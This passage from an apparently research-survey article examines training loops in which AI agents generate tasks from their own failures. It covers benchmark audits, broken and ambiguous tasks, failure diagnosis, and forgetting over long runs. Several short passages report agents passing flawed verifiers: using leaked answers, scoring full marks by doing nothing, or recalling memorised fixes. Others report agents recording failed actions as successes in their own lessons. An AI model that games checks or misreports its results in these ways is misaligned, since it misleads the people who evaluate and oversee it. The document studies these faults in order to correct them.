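This sensitivity is a bigger concern than the mixed average. On BFCL-V3, generating tasks every 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps gave scores of 62.0, 58.0, 63.0, 57.5 and 58.0. There is no obvious reason why five steps should be worse than both two and ten, so some of the variation is probably chance. The scores span 5.5 points, more than the 2.5-point advantage over random exploration. Repeated training runs with a fixed setting would show how much of that advantage is reliable.

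The evidence is stronger that the whole process improves on training with a fixed set of tasks. On BFCL-V3, the CoEvolve agent solved 20 tasks that the agent trained on fixed tasks failed, and failed 10 that the other agent solved. On AppWorld, the numbers were 28 and 16. If both agents were equally likely to win each task on which they differed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time on either benchmark alone, but only 1–2% of the time on the two combined. This calculation accounts for chance differences on individual tasks, but not between training runs. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of using feedback to guide new tasks from the benefit of adding new tasks at all.

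Yang and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came only from having a strong model write the tasks. They repeated the BFCL-V3 experiment with three models as the explorer, and used the same explorer with and without the feedback process:

| Model that explores and writes tasks | Fixed generated tasks (%) | CoEvolve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 54.0 | 59.5 |
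| Qwen-Max | 58.0 | 63.0 |

CoEvolve did better in all three cases, even when the explorer was the same small model that was being trained. A strong explorer raised the scores about as much as the feedback process did. With Qwen-Max, random exploration reached 60.5, so feedback accounts for only half of the five-point difference in the last row.

### Which parts of CoEvolve matter

Removing one signal at a time gave puzzling results. Without forgetting signals, the average fell from 49.36 to 45.18, slightly below the result for random exploration. Removing only the rare signals or only the boundary signals lowered the average to about 47.2.

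Yang and colleagues conclude that the signals complement one another and that forgetting signals matter most. This is possible, but the three drops total 8.5 points, more than twice the 3.9 points that all the feedback adds over random exploration. To produce both figures, the signals would have to depend heavily on one another. Random differences between training runs are another plausible explanation, particularly since the forgetting rule can't distinguish a lost skill from an unlucky attempt.

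The check on new tasks made a larger difference than the signals did. When Yang and colleagues stopped testing whether each new task worked, the AppWorld score fell from 35.71 to 27.38, below the 28.57 achieved with fixed tasks. The BFCL-V3 score fell from 63.0 to 58.5. Feedback is of little use if it leads to faulty tasks. A comparison between targeted and random tasks is therefore fair only if both kinds go through the same check.

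Using a mixture of tasks may also help. In another BFCL-V3 experiment, Yang and colleagues grouped the generated tasks by similarity to the benchmark's tasks. Training on either the most similar or the least similar group alone gave a score of 56.5, training on the middle group gave 59.0, and training on a mixture gave 63.0. Making the tasks more similar to the benchmark's didn't by itself improve the score.

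### Larger models and new environments

CoEvolve's main results compare trained agents with untrained ones, which makes the method's contribution look much larger than it does in a comparison with ordinary GRPO on the fixed tasks. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 1.19% to 27.98% on AppWorld's normal test, but ordinary GRPO reached 26.78%, so CoEvolve added 1.2 points, or about two tasks. On BFCL-V3, it added 5.5 points for the same model. For the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, it added 5.95 points on AppWorld and 3.0 on BFCL-V3.

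AppWorld also has a harder "challenge" test, but Yang and colleagues swap its results with those of the normal test in their text. They write that Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 23.21 points on the challenge test and 11.75 on the normal one, and take this as a sign that CoEvolve handles unstable and failure-prone behaviour well. Their table shows the larger gain on the normal test. Both gains are measured against the untrained model, and the paper gives no challenge result for GRPO alone, so the figures don't show whether feedback is especially helpful on hard tasks.

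Transfer between the two benchmarks was uneven. Training on AppWorld raised the Qwen3-4B model's BFCL-V3 score from 26.5 to 45.0, about half the gain from training on BFCL-V3 directly. Training on BFCL-V3 raised the AppWorld score only from 16.67 to 19.04, or about four tasks. Writing code for many apps may teach habits that help with simpler tool calls, but practicing those calls doesn't prepare an agent to write longer programs. Without matching results for GRPO on fixed tasks, we can't tell whether feedback improved transfer in either direction.

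Yang and colleagues report a wider comparison in two other environments. In ALFWorld, an agent completes household tasks through text commands, and in WebShop it looks for products that match a customer's request. CoEvolve scored 82.86 in ALFWorld and 80.60 in WebShop, compared with 77.85 and 75.00 for GRPO. Curriculum learning, another way of choosing tasks, scored 78.57 and 78.60, so CoEvolve led it by only two points in WebShop.

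### The same question in mathematics

The comparison is easier to control in mathematics, because researchers can choose targeted and untargeted problems from the same existing collection. In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) first train a model on a set of problems and record its accuracy on each one after every pass through the set. They count a problem as a weakness if the model's accuracy on it never reaches 50% and trends downwards.

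A problem whose accuracy falls from 3/8 to 2/8 to 1/8 meets both conditions, but one whose accuracy rises from 1/8 to 2/8 to 3/8 doesn't, because the model is learning it. Under the formula as written, a problem the model fails every time doesn't count either, because its trend is flat. This conflicts with the paper's description of the rule as a way to catch problems the model consistently fails.

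The system identifies the mathematical concepts in the weak problems, and a language model combines them into new problems. The topics with the highest failure rates get the most new problems. Another model supplies the answers, and a filter keeps the problems that the model in training solves at a rate within a set range, such as 25–75%. Training then continues on the original problems plus 40,000 new ones.

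For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on eight tests from 46.7 to 56.7, compared with the same number of extra training steps on the original problems. The gain for a 32-billion-parameter model was 7.7 points. Both averages include single attempts at two small competition tests. Averaging 32 attempts on those tests instead reduces the gains to 8.3 and 4.3 points.

This comparison controls for the amount of training but not for new material, because the targeted model practised on 40,000 problems that the other model never saw. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues controlled for new material by giving each of two models 40,000 extra problems from Big-Math. One model got the problems most similar to its past failures, and the other got a random selection. The first model did better on the full set of tests and on the competition problems, although Liang and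 colleagues show the results only as curves.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty. The model trained on random problems soon solved many of them on every attempt, and those problems then gave GRPO no training signal. The problems similar to past failures stayed difficult for longer. In another experiment, they compared generated problems of different difficulty. The easy ones gave the fastest improvement at first but soon stopped helping, while the hardest gave the longest-lasting gains. Training on the random Big-Math problems followed much the same course as training on the easy ones, so the targeted problems may have worked better because they were harder, rather than because they covered the model's weak topics.

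## Audits: broken tasks and wrong diagnoses

Some tasks are broken, but a loop that trains on an agent's failures treats those failures as the agent's fault. A broken task may have an unreachable goal, instructions that omit something the verifier requires, or a verifier that rejects correct work. Even a perfect agent would fail such a task, so broken tasks make up a larger share of the failures than of the full set of tasks.

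### How broken tasks accumulate among failures

Suppose a share b of the tasks is broken and the agent always fails them, while it fails a share f of the sound tasks. The share of its failures that come from broken tasks is

b / (b + (1 − b)f)

If 50 of 1,000 airline tasks are broken, an agent that fails 20% of the 950 sound tasks has 190 genuine failures and 50 false ones, so broken tasks account for 21% of its failures. If training lowers its failure rate on sound tasks to 5%, it has about 48 genuine failures and the same 50 false ones, and the share rises to 51%.

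| Failure rate on sound tasks | 1% of tasks broken | 5% broken | 20% broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% of failures | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 5% | 21% | 56% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% | 83% |
| 1% | 50% | 84% | 96% |

The problem grows as the agent improves, so a task set that is good enough for the first round may be a poor basis for diagnosis a few rounds later.

Repeated attempts can increase the share of broken tasks among those diagnosed. Suppose an agent fails every sound task half the time, and the loop diagnoses only the tasks the agent fails eight times out of eight, to rule out bad luck. The loop would diagnose all 50 broken tasks but fewer than four of the 950 sound ones. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a real agent would also fail some sound tasks every time, but a rule that picks the most consistent failures would still select broken tasks at a higher rate than sound ones.

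A task that the agent always fails does little direct harm in training because it produces no update. The damage comes from the diagnosis, because a language model has to explain the failure and may identify a skill the agent already has as missing.

### Flawed tests in coding benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that Kang and colleagues used to test TRACE's coding agents. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. They concluded that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

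In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. A model diagnosing that failure might decide the agent needs practice with imports. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, while its tests cover three. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

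If the 362 problems outside the audit were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Selecting problems that were hard for o3 raised the share to 59% in the audit. These flaws remained even though three experts had checked each of the 500 problems to remove such faults before the benchmark came out.

The same 82 flawed problems could account for a larger share of a stronger agent's failures. TRACE's untrained agent failed 370 of the 500 problems, so flawed ones could account for at most 22% of its failures. For the fully trained system, which failed 295, the limit is 28%. For a model that scores 80.9%, the best result OpenAI cites, the limit is 86%. The true share for such a model is probably lower, because strong models solve some of the flawed problems from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required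 a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

These faults make TRACE's scores harder to interpret, although it compared every method on the same flawed tests. They don't affect its coding diagnosis, which used other tasks.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents then investigated these under human supervision and confirmed that 200 were broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, confirmed 249. A loop that relies on a model to screen its tasks may therefore miss some faults that people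 would notice. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests are too lenient and can pass bad work, which the engineers listed as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The formula's assumption that agents always fail broken tasks is therefore too simple.

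### Faults in generated tasks

Experts wrote or checked the tasks in those benchmarks, but a training loop generates its own, which can be much worse. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model build 500 synthetic websites on which agents could practise tasks such as shopping and booking. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, including broken links, placeholder text and facts that differed between pages. Missing buttons and workflow steps were less common but were the most likely to make a task impossible. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible.

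Zhang and colleagues then used programs and language models to find the defects, and repaired them starting with those that caused others. This raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%. The repair process stops once it finds a workable sequence of actions for each task, so this figure may partly reflect how well the process met its own standard. Even if the figure is accurate, about 5% of the tasks are still impossible. As in the airline calculation, these tasks would account for about a fifth of the failures of an agent that fails 20% of sound tasks.

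Two simple checks catch many faults. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for building verifiers, reports results for both. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent performs through a computer's command line, the reference solution failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks. Another ten tasks gave no verdict, and one environment didn't build. The paper attributes these failures to the researchers' set-up and excludes the tasks. An agent working in the same set-up would still have failed, and a diagnosis based only on its trajectory might not detect the reason.

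The second check showed that in 24 of the airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*, the reference solution makes no change to the database, as when the agent should refuse a request. The official verifier can't distinguish a correct attempt at these tasks from an agent that does nothing, so an agent that never looks up the policy can get full marks. TRACE compares failures with successes, so when an agent skips a check and is wrongly counted as successful, the skill of making that check looks less important.

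Agent-World's filter wouldn't catch this fault, because a test agent can easily pass a task that rewards doing nothing.

### Ambiguous rules and wrong verdicts

A task can also have working tools and a working verifier but no single right answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, by Hongliu Cao of the travel-technology company Amadeus, audited the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* and found that ambiguous rules affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. In one task, the policy allows compensation for a delay "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the reservation. All three models Cao tested took this to mean that the passenger must change or cancel first, so they didn't offer a voucher. The answer key required one, and they failed all 12 attempts.

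GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its 28 attempts at the seven ambiguous tasks and 65% of its attempts at the others. The gap was only about five points for each of the two weaker models. This suggests that ambiguity can make a strong model look worse than it is, although the sample of ambiguous tasks and attempts is small.

Ambiguous tasks are in one way riskier than impossible ones, because agents sometimes pass them. The models passed one of the seven tasks in 9 of 12 attempts and another in 6 of 12. Success rates like these produce groups with both passes and failures, so GRPO updates the agent on these tasks and teaches it to guess which interpretation the writer of the answer key intended.

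A revised version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified. It added instructions to individual tasks but did not change the policy. Two tasks that depend on the same clause, about upgrading a basic-economy ticket and then changing the flight, now have opposite answers. A generator that writes new tasks from that policy would reproduce the ambiguity. The retail policy also contains two gaps, but neither affected a score because the shop's tools reject the actions involved.

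*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a sample of 150 attempts that five computer-use benchmarks had marked as failures, in which 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. It also cites a simplified model by Rad and colleagues, in which an agent still learns the right behaviour if the verifier passes correct work more often than incorrect work. Random errors slow this learning, but errors that favour the same behaviour every time can stop it. In one experiment that the paper cites, making half of the training verifiers too lenient lowered the agent's true ability by seven points.

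*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives examples of faulty verifiers from TMax, a large collection of command-line environments. Some rejected correct solutions because the reference answer was wrong or the tests contradicted each other. Others passed agents that had found a leaked answer. An agent trained on 3,500 random TMax environments had a lower average score than the paper's own agent, which was trained on filtered environments. The filter may also have changed the mix of tasks, so faulty verifiers may not explain the whole difference.

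### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even when the agent caused the failure, a diagnosis can identify the wrong step. Researchers measure this on failed trajectories in which a person has marked the earliest mistake that led to the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave current models trajectories from Who&When, a collection of failures by groups of cooperating agents, and asked for the number of the step where that mistake occurred.

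GPT-5.6 Sol picked the right step in 51% of the short trajectories, which average nine steps, and 25% of the long ones, which average 29. The best results from any model were 52% and 39%. Random guesses would be right about 11% and 3% of the time. The percentages are consistent with only 63 short and 28 long trajectories, so the differences between the leading models may be due to chance.

Some of this weakness may come from how models answer rather than what they can detect. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they read the trajectories. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of short trajectories, compared with 14% for the best method of prompting the model directly. However, only the classifier had been trained on labelled examples, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had already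 identified the right step.

The original mistake is often less conspicuous than its consequences. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the rest of the attempt trying to recover. A model used to find the most obvious error will tend to choose one of the recovery attempts. The paper's method, SOAP, first scores how unusual each step looks, using a language model's internal representation of the step. It then raises the score of an earlier step if unusual later steps depend on it. SOAP estimates this dependence from the model's attention to the earlier step when processing the later ones.

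With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the right step in 48% of short Who&When trajectories and 34% of long ones. The same model scored 17% and 11% when it read the whole trajectory and answered directly. Across five sets of failures, SOAP's accuracy with this model ranged from 23% to 62%.

A training loop can tolerate some of these errors because it combines many failures and depends on identifying the missing skill rather than the exact step. If the diagnosis selects steps at random, its errors will be spread over many skills, and few of those skills will look important. Consistent errors are more harmful. Suppose the airline agent searches for the wrong date, finds no seats and spends the rest of the conversation retrying. A diagnosis that always selects the last visible error will report a weakness in recovering from errors, when the agent needed practice with dates. Repeating the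 analysis, as Kang and colleagues did for TRACE, wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Learning from failures alone

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, followed diagnoses from the original failure to the agent's later performance. They tested ten language models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents learned by writing down lessons, using one of three methods:

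- ReasoningBank stores lessons in a memory and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task.
- SkillOpt edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if it improves the score on a separate set of validation tasks.
- Evo-Harness maintains general strategies along with procedures for particular kinds of task.

The four environments were ALFWorld's household tasks, WebShop, a corrected version of *τ²-Bench*, and WebArena-Verified, which has working websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. For each model, Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that it had failed all three times it tried. The agent began with no lessons and worked through these tasks in order. Only failed attempts led to new lessons, but the agent didn't know that these attempts were chosen because they had failed. It never saw a verdict, a score or a correct answer, so it had to judge for itself what had gone wrong.

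After each update, the agent retried the tasks that had produced the new lessons. At intervals, it also attempted a fixed set of held-out tasks. The lessons helped with some of the old tasks but seldom with new ones. On the WebArena forum, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 11% of the old tasks on the retry, while its held-out successes fell from 15 of 27 to 13. Those of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B fell from seven to two. In WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol's average held-out score with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1 to 23.8 out of 100. Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, one of the exceptions, improved from 21.6 to 32.2 in WebShop. Extending the ALFWorld run to 800 tasks did not produce steady improvement.

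Some of the success on old tasks may be luck. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail it four times in a row 41% of the time, and even if it learns nothing from those failures, it still has a 20% chance of succeeding on the retry. The lessons may therefore have helped less with old tasks than the results suggest, and the gap between old and new tasks may be smaller than it looks.

### Errors in the lessons

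Three annotators compared a sample of the lessons with the trajectories behind them and looked for four kinds of error. The table gives the percentage of reviewed updates with each kind, and one update could have several.

| Environment, model and method | Treated a harmful action as a success | Wrong cause | Lost or exaggerated conditions | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 41.3 | 46.5 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
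| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 43.8 | 39.7 | 28.8 | 37.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 29.9 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 21.2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| *τ²-Bench*, Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 34.0 | 53.2 | 29.8 | 42.6 |
| *τ²-Bench*, Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 37.8 | 48.6 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| *τ²-Bench*, Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 27.9 | 44.2 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
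| *τ²-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.7 | 39.0 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 43.3 | 31.3 | 23.9 | 38.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 28.2 | 32.4 | 23.9 | 36.6 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 19.7 | 24.6 | 26.2 | 23.0 |

On *τ²-Bench*, the environment most like the airline desk, Qwen3.5-27B gave a wrong cause in 44–53% of reviewed updates, depending on the method, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 39%. The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made fewer errors overall, but the *τ²-Bench* percentages are consistent with samples of only 37 to 47 updates, so the five-point gap between 39% and 44% could easily be chance. The two models also failed different tasks. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed.

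In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps searching ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf. It left the statue there and kept looking for the lamp until it ran out of steps. In the lesson it recorded, the agent praised the exhaustive search as a success.

Another agent was helping a customer with a phone fault and concluded that it should transfer a customer to a human after three unsuccessful explanations. It followed this rule in two later conversations and failed both, leaving possible repairs untried. In one, the agent had caused the confusion by telling the customer to look for menu items that were really the names of internal diagnostic tools. Zhao and colleagues didn't rerun the conversations without the rule, so it's unclear whether the agent would have failed anyway.

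Correcting the diagnosis did not reliably raise held-out scores. In five combinations of model, method and environment, Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that a person had verified as correct. This slightly improved results on the old tasks in all five, but in four of them the final held-out score was no better than with no lessons, and sometimes worse. The verified lessons were true but too closely tied to the steps of the original task. A loop that writes new tasks could have the same problem if it generates bookings that differ from the failed one only in the passenger's name.

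### What helped the lessons transfer

Zhao and colleagues then changed what Qwen3.5-27B could learn from. Showing it the official verdicts, sometimes with the expected actions, improved its held-out results only a little, as did letting it return to the environment to investigate a failure. Allowing 20 further steps for this was only slightly better than five. Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more, and a mixture of successes and failures usually fell in between.

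Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success shows a whole procedure that works, while a failure shows at most what to avoid. That is plausible, but the successes and failures also came from different tasks. The model had solved one set in all three attempts and failed the other in all three. Lessons from easy tasks may transfer better because more held-out tasks resemble them. A fairer test would use tasks the agent solves about half the time, and compare lessons from its successes with lessons from its failures on those same tasks.

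Selecting failures also risks picking out broken tasks, even though Zhao and colleagues used benchmarks that other researchers had checked. Their *τ²-Bench* pool had 178 tasks. If four of these were still broken and were among 40 consistent failures, they would be 2% of the pool but 10% of the failures.

These results don't directly refute loops that retrain an agent on verified tasks. The agents in this study kept their weights fixed, and in the main experiments they saw no verdicts. After a wrong diagnosis, such an agent may record a false lesson and follow it in every later task. A training loop that misidentifies a skill generates tasks for the wrong one, but a sound verifier still rewards only correct work. The agent therefore wastes some practice, and the result may be little different from training on random tasks. Reinforcement learning also uses the agent's successes on the new tasks,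 so the advantage of learning from success doesn't count against it.

The study is more relevant to the diagnosis step. Agent-World bases its diagnosis on failures and their verdicts, which is closest to the condition in which verdicts helped a little. Successful attempts helped more, which offers some support for including them, as TRACE does.

### Failures with several causes

An agent that lacks basic skills may fail in too many ways at once for any diagnosis to work. *RACaP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a simulated robot arm. The system improves the robot's control programs, the instructions for using them and a memory of past experience, without changing the language model's weights. In early attempts, the robot began with only basic movements, and a single failure could combine errors in seeing an object, grasping it, placing it, choosing the next action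 and knowing when to stop. The coding agent couldn't tell which program to fix, and the robot never learned to move objects reliably.

Basic skill helps because more of an agent's failures can then be traced to a single fault. Suppose a task has five parts that can each go wrong independently, and the record shows every fault. The share of failed attempts with exactly one fault is 16% if each part works half the time, and 80% if each part works 90% of the time.

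Li and colleagues therefore began with a fixed curriculum that moved from placing objects to recovering from mistakes, then to skills such as stacking and opening drawers, and finally to tasks with several goals. On 41 tasks that involved moving objects, the number solved rose from 13 to 28. The later stages raised the number solved across all 90 tasks from 40 to 48.

The system began choosing its own improvements only after that. It grouped failures that seemed to share a cause, and a coding agent proposed one change at a time. The system ran the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds, and kept the change only if the new version solved more. It kept nine of the 23 changes it tested in simulation. Some of the 14 it rejected may have been poor fixes for correctly diagnosed faults, rather than fixes based on a wrong diagnosis.

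After this second phase, the system solved only one more of the original 90 tasks. On versions with altered objects, positions or goals, which it had not used for development, successes rose from 59 to 81 of 180 attempts. Choosing improvements from failures therefore seems to have worked once the robot had basic skills. It is less certain that the curriculum was necessary, because Li and colleagues describe the early attempts without giving results and report no run that started the second phase from nothing with the same total budget.

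A training loop could test its diagnoses in a similar way, by briefly training a copy of the agent on each proposed skill and keeping only the skills that raise its score on separate tasks. This would take much more compute than testing a change to a program, since each diagnosis would need its own training run.

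## Long runs: narrowing, forgetting and collapse

Most of the loops described so far ran for only one or two rounds. Agent-World's second round raised its agents' scores less than its first, possibly because the easiest gains were gone or the loop was running out of useful tasks. Over many rounds, a loop can keep missing the same weakness, erode skills the agent had mastered, narrow to a few kinds of task, or teach the agent to avoid only the particular failures it has encountered.

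### Weaknesses the tests miss

A loop corrects only what its tests sample. Suppose the airline agent has a weakness that shows up in 1% of environments, perhaps those with flights across the international date line. If the loop tests the agent in 100 environments drawn at random, the chance that none of them reveals the weakness is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A loop that draws a new sample of environments each round will probably find the weakness soon, because the chance of missing it five rounds in a row is less than 1%. A loop that keeps the same 100 environments has a 37% chance of never finding it. Dong and colleagues describe Agent-World's arena both as resampled each round and as fixed, and the difference matters more the longer the loop runs.

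Testing the agent in an affected environment may not be enough. TRACE drops any skill that was lacking in fewer than 10% of the failed trajectories. If the agent always fails in the affected 1% of environments and fails 30% of the time elsewhere, this weakness accounts for only about 3% of its failures. It would reach the threshold only once the failure rate elsewhere fell to about 9%. It is sensible to address common weaknesses first, but a developer who runs only a few rounds may never get to the rare ones.

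A loop that finds an agent's weaknesses by comparing it with a stronger model will miss the weaknesses both models share, however many tests it runs. *SkillMentor* (Bao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the mentor, to find the weaknesses of another agent, whose weights stay fixed. The mentor explores an environment and writes eight tasks. The agent and a stronger model both attempt each task, and the mentor's reward is the stronger model's score minus the agent's, or zero if the agent did at least as well. This reward estimates regret as PAIRED does, with the stronger model as the antagonist. The mentor then writes a short page of instructions, called a skill, to correct the failure with the largest gap in scores.

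If both models fail a task, the gap is zero, so the mentor gets no reward for finding weaknesses they share. During the first 50 training steps, the average gap fell from 0.48 to 0.17 for an agent based on Qwen3.5-4B. But with the finished set of skills, that agent solved only 35% of the tasks in AppWorld, the collection of simulated apps that CoEvolve also used. The stronger model might fail some of the remaining tasks too, and others may be of kinds the mentor never wrote. A shrinking gap on the loop's own tasks is therefore weak evidence that few weaknesses remain.

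A diagnosis of one agent can also miss the weaknesses of another. The smallest model that Bao and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-0.6B, solved 13.6% of AppWorld tasks without skills, 17.1% with skills based on the failures of a 9-billion-parameter model, and 24.3% with skills based on its own failures. The larger model did about as well with the small model's skills (41.3%) as with its own (41.0%). The stronger agent fails in fewer ways, so its failures show less of what a weaker agent needs to learn.

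Shared gaps are most likely when a single model writes, checks and solves the tasks. *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, Tencent's EvoEnv. The model writes each environment as a Python program that produces puzzles, computes the answers and scores replies. After a series of automatic checks, the same model reviews the program for mistakes.

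Shi and colleagues tested these reviews on 79 programs that had passed the automatic checks. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, judged 35 of them faulty. A single review by the 4-billion-parameter model that EvoEnv was training caught 12 of those 35. Rejecting a program if any of three reviews found a fault caught 30, but about a tenth of the programs that passed all three reviews were still faulty. The true share could be higher, because GPT-5.4 may have missed some faults too.

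### Forgetting mastered skills

Training on one skill changes weights that the agent also uses for others. If every task in a round requires looking up membership tiers, the reward doesn't depend on how well the agent handles refunds, so an update that improves lookups can make the agent worse at refunds.

Shi and colleagues report a loss of ability, although it came from training on a fixed set of problems rather than on recent failures. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already good at mathematics, on a public set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model's average score on eight tests fell from 72.4% to 64.8%, and its coding score fell from 59.0% to 54.0%. It also got worse at mathematics, the subject it was trained on, with its score on the 2025 AIME competition falling from 78.8% to 65.4%. The researchers suggest that further training on problems a model always solves or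 always fails can narrow its behaviour.

The usual safeguard is *replay*, which mixes old tasks into the new training. With GRPO, an old task produces no update while the agent solves it on every attempt, so the practice doesn't strengthen the skill. Once some attempts fail, the updates tend to push the success rate back up. Replay therefore repairs forgetting after it has begun, provided that the old tasks recur often enough.

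EvoEnv includes a limited form of replay. It starts with ten hand-written environments and retires each environment after a set amount of use, but keeps a hand-written one if retiring it would leave the hand-written environments with less than 20% of the pool. This rule only limits retirement, so the hand-written share can still fall as new environments are added. The experiments don't isolate the rule's effect.

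A *regression check* runs the agent on old tasks without training it, to find any it can no longer do. One attempt at each task is rarely enough. If the agent solves each of 50 old tasks 90% of the time, it will fail about five of them on a typical run even if it has forgotten nothing. CoEvolve's forgetting signal has the same problem. Three failures in a row on one of these tasks would be much stronger evidence of forgetting, because luck alone would produce them only once in a thousand times.

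*RoboACE* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) builds regression checks into a loop for a simulated robot arm. Language models revise two sets of software around the robot's models, without changing any weights. Each set consists of prompts, skills, tools and notes. One set chooses the practice tasks, and the other turns instructions into movements.

Each round starts by revising the task-choosing software. This step keeps, replaces or adds practice tasks, and retains some familiar ones that could reveal a regression. The system then holds these tasks and an internal benchmark constant, including the objects' starting positions. It compares the old movement software with proposed revisions on the same tasks, and can keep the old version if the revisions don't help.

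In one round, the system kept 27 practice tasks and added three that involved drawers. One of these was to put a pudding in place and then close the drawer. The instructions for the drawer skill didn't clearly distinguish the drawer's handle from a reference point on its front. The revised instructions required the robot to locate the handle and check that it had the right drawer before moving. Successes on the fixed set of 54 tasks rose from 48 to 50.

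That total rules out a large regression but not a small one. The robot may have gained two tasks and lost none, or gained five and lost three. A regression check is more useful if it compares results task by task.

The campaign left records of 27 rounds. Zhao and colleagues then tested the first and last versions on 200 tasks from each of four related benchmarks. They had used only one of these, LIBERO, during development, and they gave its tasks new starting positions for the test. The table shows the success rates, along with scores for the fixed controller that the robot's software calls to move the arm.

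| Benchmark | Controller alone | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.9 | 63.5 | 99.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 92.0 | 64.5 | 94.5 |
| LIBERO-PRO | 60.5 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| LIBERO-X | 11.5 | 19.5 | 30.5 |

Most of the improvement on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, where the gains were largest, made up for a poor start, because the first version did much worse than the controller did without the extra software. The last version beat the controller alone by 13.5 and 19 points on the two harder benchmarks, which is better evidence that the robot acquired something new.

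These results come from a single campaign, and Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat it without the regression checks, so the checks may have contributed little. Recovering a lost skill is also easier here than when retraining an agent, because if a revision to the software breaks a skill, the developer can restore that one file. Going back to an agent's earlier weights would also remove everything it had learned since.

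### Collapse of the task-setter

A learned task-setter can narrow the curriculum even if each task it chooses is a good one. Suppose it gives a share q_i of the training to difficulty setting i and earns a reward r_i for tasks at that setting. Its average reward is the sum of q_i r_i over all the settings. To maximize this, it should put all the training on the setting with the highest reward, even if that reward is only slightly higher than the others. If success at that setting depends on luck, training stagnates as it did in the T-mazes.

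A common safeguard is a bonus for variety, λH, where H is the *entropy* of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and λ controls the size of the bonus. The best shares are then proportional to

exp(r_i / λ)

so a small λ still lets one setting take nearly everything.

A student project for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford University used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A small network chose how many numbers to use, how large they were and how large the target was. Its reward was learnability plus a variety bonus with λ = 0.01. The student trained a language model with half a billion parameters on problems from four sources, then tried two repairs. The test had 50 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

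| Source of training problems | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original fixed dataset | 59.0 |
| Random settings | 49.4 |
| Hand-designed schedule from easy to hard | 44.1 |
| Learned curriculum, λ = 0.01 | 40.5 |
| Learned curriculum, λ = 0.3 | 51.4 |
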